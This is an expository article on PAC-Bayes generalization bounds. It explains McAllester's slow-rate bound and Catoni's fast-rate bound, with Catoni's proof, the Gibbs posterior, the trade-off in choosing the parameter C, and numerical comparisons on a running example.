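# Catoni's fast-rate PAC-Bayes bound and the bounds that match or improve it

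## What a PAC-Bayes bound says, and what its rate means

In statistical learning theory, a PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on the average error that a randomised predictor makes on new data. The limit depends on two quantities that the learner can compute: the predictor's error on the training examples, and the distance between the distribution over predictors that training produced and a reference distribution chosen before training. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term. "Probably" means that an unlucky training sample can make the limit false, with a small probability that the user chooses. "Bayes" refers to the reference distribution, which resembles a Bayesian prior but doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs for the bound to hold.

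David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, building on work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson. John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened them in 2001 and 2002. Olivier Catoni took a different approach in a 2003 preprint and a 2007 monograph. His 2007 bound adds a term to the training error that shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, rather than like 1/√m as in McAllester's bound. However, Catoni's bound also multiplies the training error by a constant above 1.

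### Samples, losses and randomised predictors

An unknown probability distribution generates examples, such as images paired with their correct labels. The learner receives m examples drawn independently from this distribution (an independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., sample). A predictor h maps an image to a guessed label, and a loss function scores the guess with a number between 0 and 1. The most common choice is the zero–one loss, which is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one.

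The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example. The empirical risk R̂(h) is its average loss on the sample. A classifier that mislabels 200 of 10,000 training images has an empirical risk of 0.02. Its risk is unknown because the distribution is unknown, and the purpose of a bound is to give information about that risk. Bounds of this kind rely on the i.i.d. assumption, so they don't cover the example in Seldin (2025), *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, of a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and then has to read Twitter.

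A randomised predictor is a probability distribution Q over predictors. For each new example, the user draws a fresh h from Q and applies it. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the averages of R(h) and R̂(h) under Q. If Q puts probability ½ on a classifier with 100 training mistakes out of 10,000 and ½ on one with 300, then R̂(Q) = 0.02. The bounds limit R(Q), but a single predictor drawn from Q can have a higher risk. A majority vote among the predictors needs its own analysis.

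### Why a chosen predictor needs a bound for all candidates

Take a predictor h that somebody fixed before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random variables, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( log(1/δ) / (2m) ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the added term is 0.012, so an empirical risk of 0.02 certifies a risk of at most 0.032.

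The inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold when the data are used to choose h. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each: with enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Seldin's second example quantifies the effect. Suppose there are 2m students, and the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an odd or an even day. The learner sees m students and may choose any mapping from IDs to "odd" and "even". Some mapping fits the sample perfectly, so the empirical risk is 0. But the learner has not seen at least half the students and can only guess for them, so the risk is at least ¼, however large m is.

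The usual solution is to prove an inequality that holds for every candidate simultaneously, so that it holds for the selected one however it was chosen. With M candidates, we can use the union bound (the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities) and allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/M, so log(1/δ) in Hoeffding's inequality becomes log(M/δ). Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, considers 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where the best classifier has an empirical risk of 0.26. At δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.322. If there had been only one classifier from the start, the bound would have been 0.299.

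A hundred candidates therefore raise the bound only a little, but a neural network can have far more. Alquier's second example is a small network with about a million weights, each +1 or −1. It classifies all 10,000 training images correctly. Here M is 2 to the power 1,000,100, and the formula gives about 5.9 (Alquier prints 13.58). Both values are useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. A bound of 1 or more is called vacuous.

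The learner can divide δ, which Seldin describes as a confidence budget, unequally among the candidates. If candidate h gets the share P(h)·δ, where the shares P(h) add up to at most 1, the bound for h contains the term log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ). Candidates that looked promising in advance get a larger share and therefore a smaller term. The shares must be fixed before the data arrive, because otherwise Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the individual candidates. This works for countable sets. For a continuous set, such as all real-valued weight vectors, a smooth P gives every candidate a share of zero, which makes the term infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by using a term that depends on a distribution over candidates instead of a single candidate.

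### Prior, posterior and the two relative entropies

The learner fixes a distribution P, called the prior, in advance and ends up with a distribution Q, called the posterior. The posterior may depend on the data in any way and need not come from Bayes' rule. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, treats the prior as the learner's bias and assumes no relationship between it and nature. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it is looser.

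The price of moving from P to Q is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(Q‖P) = the average, over h drawn from Q, of log( Q(h)/P(h) ).

KL(Q‖P) is zero when Q = P, positive otherwise, and infinite if Q puts weight where P has none. Suppose P spreads its weight evenly over M = 1,024 predictors. A posterior that puts all its weight on one of them has KL = log 1,024 ≈ 6.93, the same log M term that a union bound gives. A posterior spread evenly over the better half has KL = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Spreading weight over predictors that do equally well therefore gives a smaller KL than picking one of them. In the continuous case, let P be a standard Gaussian over weight vectors and Q a Gaussian of the same shape centred on a vector w. Then KL is finite and equals ½‖w‖², half the squared length of w, as McAllester's tutorial notes.

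Several later bounds also use a small relative of this quantity, the binary relative entropy between two coin flips with success probabilities q and p:

kl(q,p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

kl(0.5, 0.6) is 0.020, while kl(0, 0.1) is 0.105, so the same gap of 0.1 gives a value five times as large near zero. Seldin shows that a fixed predictor with true error rate p has an error frequency of exactly q on m examples with probability at most e^(−m·kl(q,p)). On 100 examples, a predictor with a true error rate of 0.1 makes no mistakes with probability 0.00003. A predictor with a true error rate of 0.6 makes exactly 50 mistakes with probability at most 0.13.

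### McAllester's bound

Fix a prior P and a δ between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the following holds for all posteriors Q at once:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

The learner can lower R̂(Q) by concentrating Q on predictors that did well on the sample, but this raises KL(Q‖P), and the best posterior balances the two. Because the inequality holds for all Q at once, the user can try any number of training procedures, compute the right-hand side for each result and keep the smallest without adding a correction, but cannot choose the prior this way.

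Because δ appears inside the logarithm, a failure probability ten times smaller adds only log 10 ≈ 2.3 to the numerator. The remaining term, log(2√m), is harder to motivate. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced it from log(2m) and wondered whether it is necessary at all. At m = 10,000 the term is 5.3. Its effect is clearest when the learner ignores the data and keeps Q = P. The square root is then 0.020, compared with 0.012 from Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed predictor.

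The formula above differs a little from McAllester's original. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) point out in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* that the formula above comes from loosening the later bound of Seeger and Langford and using Maurer's constant. McAllester's first version for general sets of predictors, as Alquier quotes it, has log(1/δ) + (5/2) log m + 8 in place of log(2√m/δ), and 2m − 1 in place of 2m. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) has log(2m) + log(1/δ), again over 2m − 1. These differences change the bound slightly but not its rate. The form with 2√m is now standard. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) uses it to compare two priors over decision trees, and at 300 examples finds square-root terms between 0.107 and 0.138.

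### The running example

One set of numbers will serve for every bound: m = 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) = 97. A KL of 97 is the price of singling out one predictor among about 2¹⁴⁰ equally weighted ones, or, in the Gaussian case, of moving the centre to a weight vector of length 13.9. The numbers are convenient because they make the complexity term

A = (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / m = (97 + 3.0) / 10,000

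almost exactly 0.01. There are two cases, one with an empirical risk of 0.02 and one with an empirical risk of 0.

For McAllester's bound, log(2√m/δ) = log 4,000 ≈ 8.3. The fraction under the root is 105.3/20,000 ≈ 0.0053, and its square root is about 0.073. The bound is therefore about 0.02 + 0.073 = 0.093 in the first case (0.101 with McAllester's original constants) and 0.073 in the second. Neither value is vacuous, but the first is more than four times the training error. The second case shows a weakness of the bound. The square root does not depend on the empirical risk, so the added term is just as large even though the predictor made no mistakes on 10,000 examples.

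### 1/√m against 1/m

A bound has a slow rate if its complexity contribution is of order 1/√m, and a fast rate if it is of order 1/m. A mixed rate combines a 1/m term with a 1/√m term that vanishes when the empirical risk is zero. With KL held at 97 and δ at 0.05, more data affect the bounds as follows.

| Examples m | Complexity term A | McAllester's square-root term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.073 |
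| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0073 |

Increasing the data a hundredfold divides A by a hundred but McAllester's square-root term by only about ten. McAllester's term takes roughly 536,000 examples to fall to 0.01, which A reaches with 10,000.

A is only part of a fast-rate bound, which also contains constants and, in Catoni's case, an enlarged empirical risk. The table also holds KL fixed, but in practice KL usually grows with m, because a learner with more data moves further from the prior. Maurer calls growth faster than log m the generic case in machine learning. If KL grew in proportion to m, neither column would shrink as m increased.

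The benefit of a fast rate also depends on the size of A. Ignoring the small log(2√m) piece, McAllester's term is √(A/2), which is about seven times A when A = 0.01 but equals A when A = ½. A fast rate therefore helps most when the KL is small relative to m, and much less for a large network whose KL is comparable to m.

### Notation in the literature

The literature has no common notation, and some letters change meaning from one work to the next.

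| Quantity | Symbol here | McAllester | Alquier | Seldin | Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | m | N | n | n | n |
| Failure probability | δ | δ | ε | δ | β |
| Prior | P | P | π | π | ℚ |
| Posterior | Q | Q | ρ | ρ | ℙ |
| Risk of one predictor | R | L | R | L | ℛ |
| Empirical risk | R̂ | L̂ | r | L̂ | ℛ̂ |
| Catoni's parameter, or its nearest counterpart | C | 1/λ | λ/n | λ | λ/n |

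Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues swap the roles that most authors give to Q-like and P-like letters. Alquier writes C for the largest possible loss, which is 1 throughout here. The letter β is sometimes a failure probability and sometimes a tuning parameter. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) it appears in a bound that is linear in the empirical risk, and some authors use it for Catoni's parameter. Catoni's parameter, written C here, is a positive number that the user must fix before seeing the data, and McAllester's bound has no such parameter.

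## Catoni's theorem and its proof

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proves the fast-rate bound as Theorem 1.2.6. Before seeing the data, the user fixes the prior P, the failure probability δ and a positive number C. (The monograph works with λ = mC.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ Φ⁻¹( R̂(Q) + A/C )

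= [1 − exp(−C·R̂(Q) − A)] / (1 − e^(−C))

≤ [C·R̂(Q) + A] / (1 − e^(−C)).

Here A is the complexity term defined earlier, and Φ is a function that depends on C and arises in the proof. The first two lines are equal because the second writes out the inverse of Φ. We call this bound the exponential form. The last line, the linear form, is slightly larger but easier to read.

In the running example, A is 0.01. With C = 1 and an empirical risk of 0.02, the exponential form gives a bound of 0.0468 and the linear form 0.0475, compared with 0.093 from McAllester's bound. With an empirical risk of 0, the three bounds are 0.0157, 0.0158 and 0.073.

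As with McAllester's bound, Q may depend on the data without an extra term. But C must be chosen independently of the data, and trying several values on the data and keeping the best requires an extra term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give a later version that holds for all λ at once, with a small logarithmic penalty.

### One predictor

Start with the zero–one loss and a single predictor h that somebody chose before seeing the sample. On each example h errs with probability R(h), so the error indicator is a Bernoulli variable, a biased coin flip with values 1 and 0. Catoni looks at the average of exp(−C × indicator), known as a Laplace transform. With only two outcomes, the average is easy to write down:

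(1 − R(h)) + R(h)·e^(−C) = 1 − (1 − e^(−C))·R(h).

The examples are independent, so for the total number of mistakes, m·R̂(h), the individual averages multiply. Writing E_S for the average over samples,

E_S[ exp(−mC·R̂(h)) ] = [1 − (1 − e^(−C))·R(h)]^m.

Now define

Φ(p) = −(1/C)·log( 1 − (1 − e^(−C))·p ).

The right-hand side is then exp(−mC·Φ(R(h))), and dividing both sides by it gives

E_S[ exp( mC·(Φ(R(h)) − R̂(h)) ) ] = 1.

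This is Lemma 1.1.1 of the monograph, except that the lemma has ≤ instead of the equals sign. Φ is increasing and convex, maps the unit interval onto itself, and lies below the diagonal. For C = 1, Φ(0.1) is 0.065 and Φ(0.5) is 0.380. As C goes to 0, Φ approaches the identity. Solving q = Φ(p) for p gives Φ⁻¹(q) = (1 − e^(−Cq))/(1 − e^(−C)), which explains the exponential form of the bound.

For i.i.d. examples and the zero–one loss, this step is an equality. Catoni assumes that the examples are independent but not that they come from the same distribution, and in that more general case the concavity of the logarithm gives the inequality. Losses strictly between 0 and 1 also give an inequality, because the curve e^(−Cx) lies below the straight line between its endpoints on the unit interval, so a fractional loss has a smaller transform than a Bernoulli variable with the same mean. *Leveraging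 PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) uses a lemma of Maurer's to cover such losses.

In earlier versions of the work, Catoni replaced the exact transform with a Bernstein bound, an estimate based on the variance of the loss. Catoni remarks in the monograph, and earlier in the May 2006 preprint *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning*, that the exact transform turned out both simpler and tighter.

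When R(h) = 0.02 and C = 1, the quantity to control, the logarithm of the average of exp(C·(R(h) − indicator)), has an exact value of 0.0073. The usual Bernstein estimate is 0.0141, about twice as large, and Hoeffding's estimate, C²/8, is 0.125. Hoeffding's estimate does not depend on the error rate, so it is very loose for a predictor that rarely errs.

To turn the lemma into a bound, Catoni uses Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

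R(h) ≤ Φ⁻¹( R̂(h) + log(1/δ)/(mC) ).

For a single predictor h, the user can choose C after seeing the data. The inequality is strictest at a value of C that depends on R(h), which is unknown but not random. If the inequality holds at that value, it holds at every other value, so it holds for all C on one event of probability 1 − δ (Lemma 1.1.2). This argument fails when Q depends on the sample, because R(Q) is then random and the strictest value of C varies with it.

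Catoni illustrates the single-predictor bound with 1,000 examples, an error rate of 0.2 and a confidence level of 0.99. The bound is 0.2402 at λ = 234 (C = 0.234), while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.248. The linear form gives 0.246 at the same λ, so it loses most of the advantage over Hoeffding's inequality at an error rate this high.

### From one predictor to every posterior

Let U(h) = mC·(Φ(R(h)) − R̂(h)), which is large when h looks much better on the sample than it is. By Lemma 1.1.1, the average of e^{U(h)} over samples is at most 1 for each fixed h, but the theorem has to hold for all posteriors at once.

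Catoni first averages over predictors drawn from the prior. Every h has a sample average of at most 1, so the average over h does too. The integrand is non-negative, so Fubini's theorem allows the two averages to change places:

E_S[ E_P[ e^U ] ] ≤ 1.

The exchange is exact, but it requires a prior P that does not depend on the data. If P varied with the sample, there would be no fixed distribution to average over first.

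Next comes the change of measure, which replaces the average over P with an average over Q. For a bounded function g, let P_g be the distribution proportional to P(h)·e^(g(h)). Lemma 1.1.3 states that for every Q with a finite KL from P,

log E_P[e^g] = E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P) + KL(Q‖P_g).

To check it, write log(Q/P_g) as log(Q/P) − g + log E_P[e^g] and average over Q. The last KL is never negative and is zero when Q = P_g, so

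log E_P[e^g] = the largest value, over all Q, of E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P).

Alquier credits the general result to Donsker and Varadhan, and the case of finitely many predictors to Kullback. In convex analysis, the log-Laplace transform and the KL divergence are dual to each other.

For example, suppose there are two predictors, P gives each probability ½, and g is 2 on the first and 0 on the second. Then log E_P[e^g] ≈ 1.434. The difference E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P) is 1 − 0 = 1 when Q = P, and 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.307 when Q puts all its weight on the first predictor. It is largest when Q = P_g, which puts about 0.881 of the weight on the first predictor, and it then equals log E_P[e^g].

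Setting g = U gives E_Q[U] − KL(Q‖P) ≤ log E_P[e^U] for every Q at once, and the right-hand side doesn't contain Q. Hence

E_S[ exp( the largest value, over all Q, of E_Q[U] − KL(Q‖P) ) ] ≤ 1.

The maximum over Q is inside the average over samples, so the inequality holds even when Q is the least favourable posterior for each sample. It therefore holds for any posterior that a training procedure might produce.

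For a given Q, the slack in this step is KL(Q‖P_U). It is zero when Q = P_U, which represents the worst overfitting because it favours the predictors whose true risk most exceeds their training error. A sensible learner would not aim for P_U and could not compute it, since it depends on the unknown risks. The step therefore has some slack for ordinary learning.

E_Q[U] contains the average of Φ(R(h)) over Q, but the theorem concerns Φ(R(Q)). Since Φ is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that the average is at least Φ(R(Q)), and Catoni substitutes this smaller quantity to get Theorem 1.1.4. The substitution loosens the bound only if the predictors under Q have different risks. With C = 1, the two quantities differ by about 0.00002 for a Q split evenly between risks of 0.01 and 0.03, and by 0.018 for an even split between 0 and 0.5.

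Markov's inequality finishes the proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

mC·(Φ(R(Q)) − R̂(Q)) − KL(Q‖P) ≤ log(1/δ).

Dividing by mC gives Φ(R(Q)) ≤ R̂(Q) + A/C, and applying the increasing function Φ⁻¹ to both sides gives the exponential form. Markov's inequality contributes the log(1/δ) inside A, which is 3 of the 100 units in the running example. Catoni's bound has no counterpart to the log(2√m) in McAllester's bound, because the average to which Markov's inequality is applied is already at most 1.

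Catoni also gives a version without log(1/δ), Theorem 1.2.1, whose proof replaces the Markov step with another use of Jensen's inequality. It only guarantees that the computed bound, averaged over samples, is at least the average risk. On a given sample the bound can be smaller than the risk, and Catoni calls using it to choose an estimator "a hazardous business".

The linear form follows from 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x with x = C·R̂(Q) + A. For small x, this inequality loosens the bound by a fraction of about x/2. In the running example with C = 1, x = 0.03, so the bound is about 1.5% looser, but the gap grows with the training error.

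It matters a great deal in one use of the theorem. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) applies the bound to the complementary loss, 1 minus the original one, and obtains a lower limit on the risk:

R(Q) ≥ 1 − Φ⁻¹( 1 − R̂(Q) + A/C ).

In the running example with C = 1 and an empirical risk of 0.02, this puts the risk above 0.006. Substituting the complementary loss here would give a negative lower limit, because that loss is close to 1, where the linear form is poor.

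### The Gibbs posterior

Since the theorem holds for every Q, the learner can ask which Q makes the bound smallest. For fixed C, both forms increase with the same quantity,

λ·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), with λ = mC.

Lemma 1.1.3 answers this too. With g = −λ·R̂, it shows that the smallest possible value is −log Z, where Z = E_P[exp(−λ·R̂(h))], and that the Gibbs posterior attains it:

Q(h) = P(h)·exp(−λ·R̂(h)) / Z.

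λ·R̂(h) is C times the number of training mistakes, so each mistake multiplies a predictor's weight by e^(−C). With C = 1, a predictor with ten more mistakes than another of equal prior weight gets about 1/22,000 of its posterior weight. Substituting the minimum into the exponential form gives

R(Q) ≤ [1 − (δZ)^(1/m)] / (1 − e^(−C)).

The monograph's subtitle is *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*, and much of its vocabulary comes from statistical mechanics. In that field, a Gibbs measure describes a system of many particles at a given temperature, with less weight on states of higher energy. For Catoni, each predictor corresponds to a state, its training error to the state's energy, and λ to the inverse temperature. At λ = 0 the temperature is infinite and the posterior equals the prior. As λ grows, the temperature falls and the posterior concentrates on the predictors with the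 fewest training mistakes, which correspond to the ground state.

The quantity −(1/λ)·log Z corresponds to the free energy in physics. It equals the minimum of R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ over Q, so it balances low energy against staying close to the prior. Catoni's introduction uses the name for a version that also averages over samples inside the logarithm. Holding C fixed as the sample grows means lowering the temperature, 1/λ, in proportion to 1/m.

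Z can be hard to compute because it is an average over the whole prior. To avoid this problem, *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* derives a variant of Catoni's bound with a computable term in place of Z. Catoni points to Monte Carlo methods for sampling from the Gibbs posterior, and notes that the learner may prefer another family of distributions for computational reasons. Alquier gives the example of a Gaussian whose centre and width minimise the bound. Any such choice gives a valid bound, though a larger one than the Gibbs posterior gives with the same C. Alquier also warns that λ affects both the bound and the Gibbs posterior, so a poor value can worsen the predictor as well as loosen the guarantee.

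The monograph also constructs Q from a single trained classifier, by restricting the prior P to the predictors that label every training input as that classifier does. R̂(Q) is then the classifier's training error, and KL(Q‖P) is log(1/p), where p is the prior weight of that set of predictors. If the class of predictors has Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way), the m training inputs divide it into at most (em/d)^d such sets. When the chosen set has at least the average prior weight, the KL is at most d·log(em/d), which is 79 for d = 10 and m = 10,000. The bound applies to Q, not to the trained classifier. Catoni expects the two to agree on most new inputs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

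### One draw from Q

Theorem 1.2.6 limits the average risk under Q. Someone who draws one predictor and keeps it needs Theorem 1.2.7. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

R(h) ≤ Φ⁻¹( R̂(h) + [log(Q(h)/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / (mC) ).

The proof is shorter and uses neither the duality lemma nor the convexity of Φ. It starts from E_S[E_P[e^U]] ≤ 1 and rewrites the average over P as an average over Q of e^{U(h)}·P(h)/Q(h), leaving out predictors with zero weight under Q. Markov's inequality then gives the result.

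The bound for a single drawn predictor replaces the KL with the log-ratio at that predictor, which averages to the KL over Q. In the Gaussian version of the running example, the log-ratio has mean 97 and standard deviation 13.9. With a training error of 0.02 and C = 1, a draw whose log-ratio is one standard deviation above the mean has a bound of 0.049 instead of 0.047.

The guarantee is also weaker in that it holds for one rule that turns samples into posteriors, not for all posteriors at once. A user who tries several training procedures and keeps the best must therefore adjust the bound to account for that choice.

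For the Gibbs posterior, the log-ratio is −λ·R̂(h) − log Z. The training error of the drawn predictor cancels, so every draw gets the same bound. Catoni points out that this bound is identical to the one Theorem 1.2.6 gives for the average.

### Two bounds with the same name

The literature also calls a slow-rate inequality "Catoni's bound". In the notation used here it is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + C/8 + A/C.

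Alquier uses the name "Catoni's bound" for the slow-rate bound, which he takes essentially from Catoni's earlier preprint, and later introduces Theorem 1.2.6 under the heading "Catoni's bound (another one)". The slow-rate proof differs at the first step, where it uses Hoeffding's estimate C²/8 in place of the exact Bernoulli transform. Hoeffding's estimate amounts to Φ(p) ≥ p − C/8, so the slow-rate bound follows from Theorem 1.2.6 and is never smaller than the exponential form with the same C.

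In the running example with an empirical risk of 0.02, the slow-rate bound is 0.155 at C = 1. It is smallest at C = √(8A) ≈ 0.28, where it equals R̂(Q) + √(A/2) ≈ 0.091, about the same as McAllester's bound.

Recent papers attach Catoni's name to different inequalities. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, call the Hoeffding-based inequality "the Catoni bound" and cite the 2007 monograph for it. *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* uses "Catoni upper bound" for the inequality with Φ⁻¹, and *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* (2019) likewise cites Theorem 1.2.6 as Catoni's fast-rate bound. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) credits Catoni and Maurer with a third inequality, the kl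 bound. The formula identifies the bound more reliably than the name does. Theorem 1.2.6 has 1 − e^(−C) in the denominator, while the slow-rate bound has the separate term C/8.

The sign in that denominator also needs checking, because one online version of Alquier's survey prints the linear form with e^(λ/n) where the monograph has e^(−λ/n). At C = 1, the misprint changes the factor in front of the empirical risk from 1.58 to −0.58.

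## Why the rate is 1/m, and what the inflation constant costs

The linear form of Catoni's bound is a sum of two parts:

R(Q) ≤ [C/(1 − e^(−C))]·R̂(Q) + [1/(1 − e^(−C))]·A.

For fixed C, the term with A is a constant times (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/m, so it shrinks like 1/m if the KL stays the same. McAllester's bound contains the square root of almost the same quantity. The inflation constant C/(1 − e^(−C)), which multiplies the empirical risk, doesn't depend on m. *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* justifies the name "fast rate" on the grounds that, after training, the empirical risk is usually small and the KL term dominates.

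### Rare errors vary little

On m examples, a fixed predictor with risk p makes mp mistakes on average, with variance mp(1 − p). On 10,000 examples, a predictor with p = 0.5 makes 5,000 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and one with p = 0.01 makes 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. The standard deviation of the empirical risk is therefore 0.005 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second. For small p it is about √(p/m), which is of order 1/m when p is of order 1/m.

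Hoeffding's estimate, C²/8, does not use this. It equals ½·C²·¼, where ¼ is the variance of a fair coin, the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. For a Bernoulli variable with mean p, the exact transform gives roughly ½·C²·p(1 − p) when C is small, and at most p·(C − 1 + e^(−C)) for any positive C.

In the slow-rate bound, Hoeffding's estimate becomes the fluctuation term C/8. This term shrinks only if C does, but a smaller C makes A/C larger, so even the best compromise is of order √A. With the Bernoulli transform, the corresponding inequality is

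R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + R(Q)·(C − 1 + e^(−C))/C + A/C.

The fluctuation term is now a fraction of R(Q), about 0.37 of it at C = 1. Moving it to the left side leaves R(Q)·(1 − e^(−C))/C, and dividing by (1 − e^(−C))/C gives the linear form. C can stay fixed as m grows, so A enters linearly. The same division enlarges the empirical risk, so the step that gives the fast rate also produces the inflation constant.

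### The two multipliers

The inflation constant exceeds 1 for every positive C, because 1 − e^(−C) is less than C. It is about 1 + C/2 for small C and about C for large C. Catoni bounds it above by 1/(1 − C/2) for C below 2. The multiplier of A is about 1/C for small C and falls towards 1 as C grows. In the running example, where A = 0.01, the linear form gives the following values.

| C | Inflation constant | Multiplier of A | Bound, empirical risk 0.02 | Bound, empirical risk 0 |
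|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 10.5 | 0.126 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.54 | 0.051 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 1.16 | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 5.03 | 1.01 | 0.111 | 0.010 |

With an empirical risk of 0.02, Catoni's bound is larger than McAllester's 0.093 at both ends of the table. At C = 0.1 the complexity part alone is 0.105, and at C = 5 the inflated empirical risk alone is 0.101. Catoni's bound is smaller for any C between about 0.15 and 4, so a rough guess at C is enough here.

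Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best C for the linear form solves

e^C − 1 − C = A/R̂(Q),

and that the bound there equals R̂(Q)·e^C. In the running example this gives C = 0.86 and a bound of 0.0472. With A still at 0.01, the best C is about 2.6 for an empirical risk of 0.001 and 0.30 for an empirical risk of 0.2. In that last case the linear form gives 0.270, hardly better than McAllester's 0.273, while the exponential form gives 0.260.

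For the exponential form, Catoni approximates the best C by √(2A/(R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q)))). The derivation assumes that C·R̂(Q) is much larger than A. In the running example it is only about twice as large, but the formula still gives C = 1.01 and a bound of 0.0468, close to the 0.0465 obtained with the optimal C = 0.87.

### More data with C fixed

Suppose that m grows while the KL stays at 97 and the empirical risk at 0.02. The complexity part vanishes, so for C = 1 the linear form tends to 1.58 × 0.02 = 0.0316 and the exponential form to 0.0313. McAllester's bound instead tends to the empirical risk itself, 0.02, and becomes tighter than the C = 1 bound at about 370,000 examples.

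A user who knows m in advance can choose a smaller C for a larger sample. The third column of the next table uses C = 100/√m.

| Examples m | C = 1 | C = 100/√m | McAllester |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0926 |
| 100,000 | 0.0332 | 0.0270 | 0.0431 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0318 | 0.0221 | 0.0273 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0317 | 0.0206 | 0.0223 |

If C = c/√m, the bound tends to the empirical risk, but only at the slow rate of 1/√m. Inflation adds about c·R̂(Q)/(2√m), and the complexity term is about (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/(c√m). *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes* makes the general point that the inflation constant tends to 1 as C goes to 0, but the constants hidden in the 1/m term get worse.

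The slow rate obtained this way still has a better constant than McAllester's. With the best c, the bound adds about √(2·R̂(Q)·A) to the empirical risk, while McAllester's adds √(A/2). At an empirical risk of 0.02, the first amount is about 3.5 times smaller than the second.

Alquier writes that PAC-Bayes bounds computed from data are in general of order 1/√m, and of order 1/m only in the noiseless case, yet other authors call Catoni's bound fast without that restriction. These claims do not conflict, because Alquier's rate describes the distance between the bound and the empirical risk, while the other authors are describing only the complexity part, with C fixed.

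### No training errors

If R̂(Q) = 0, there is nothing to inflate. The exponential form becomes (1 − e^(−A))/(1 − e^(−C)), which falls as C grows. Catoni's Theorem 1.2.8 includes the limit: with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q with zero empirical risk satisfies

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−A).

In the running example this is 0.00995, compared with 0.073 from McAllester's bound. Taking the limit does not lower the confidence level. Without training errors, a larger C always gives a smaller bound, so if the inequality holds for one C, it also holds for every smaller C. The events on which it holds are therefore nested, and their intersection still has probability at least 1 − δ.

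For a single predictor fixed in advance, the KL is zero and the bound is 1 − δ^(1/m), or 0.0003 for 10,000 examples. This bound cannot be improved, because a predictor with risk p makes no mistakes on m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, which equals δ exactly when p = 1 − δ^(1/m).

However, R̂(Q) = 0 requires Q to give zero probability to predictors that make a training mistake. A Gaussian centred on the weights of a network that fits its data perfectly will usually give some probability to networks that make mistakes. The prior restricted to the error-free predictors does meet the condition. If those predictors have total prior probability w, the KL is log(1/w) and the bound is 1 − (δw)^(1/m). A KL of 97 corresponds to a w of about 7 × 10⁻⁴³.

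A few training errors raise the bound only slightly if C is chosen to suit the error rate. With an empirical risk of 0.0001 and C = 4.7, the linear form gives a bound of 0.0106.

### Choosing C

The best C depends on R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which the user knows only after training. For each C, the bound in Theorem 1.2.6 can fail on a set of samples with probability up to δ, and this set can differ from one C to another. A user who computes the bound for all five values in the table above and reports the smallest needs all five to hold, and the probability that at least one fails could be as high as 5δ, or 0.25.

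A union bound fixes this by allowing each of the five values a failure probability of δ/5. This adds log 5 ≈ 1.6 to mA, increasing it from 100 to about 101.6. At C = 1, the linear bound rises from 0.0475 to 0.0477.

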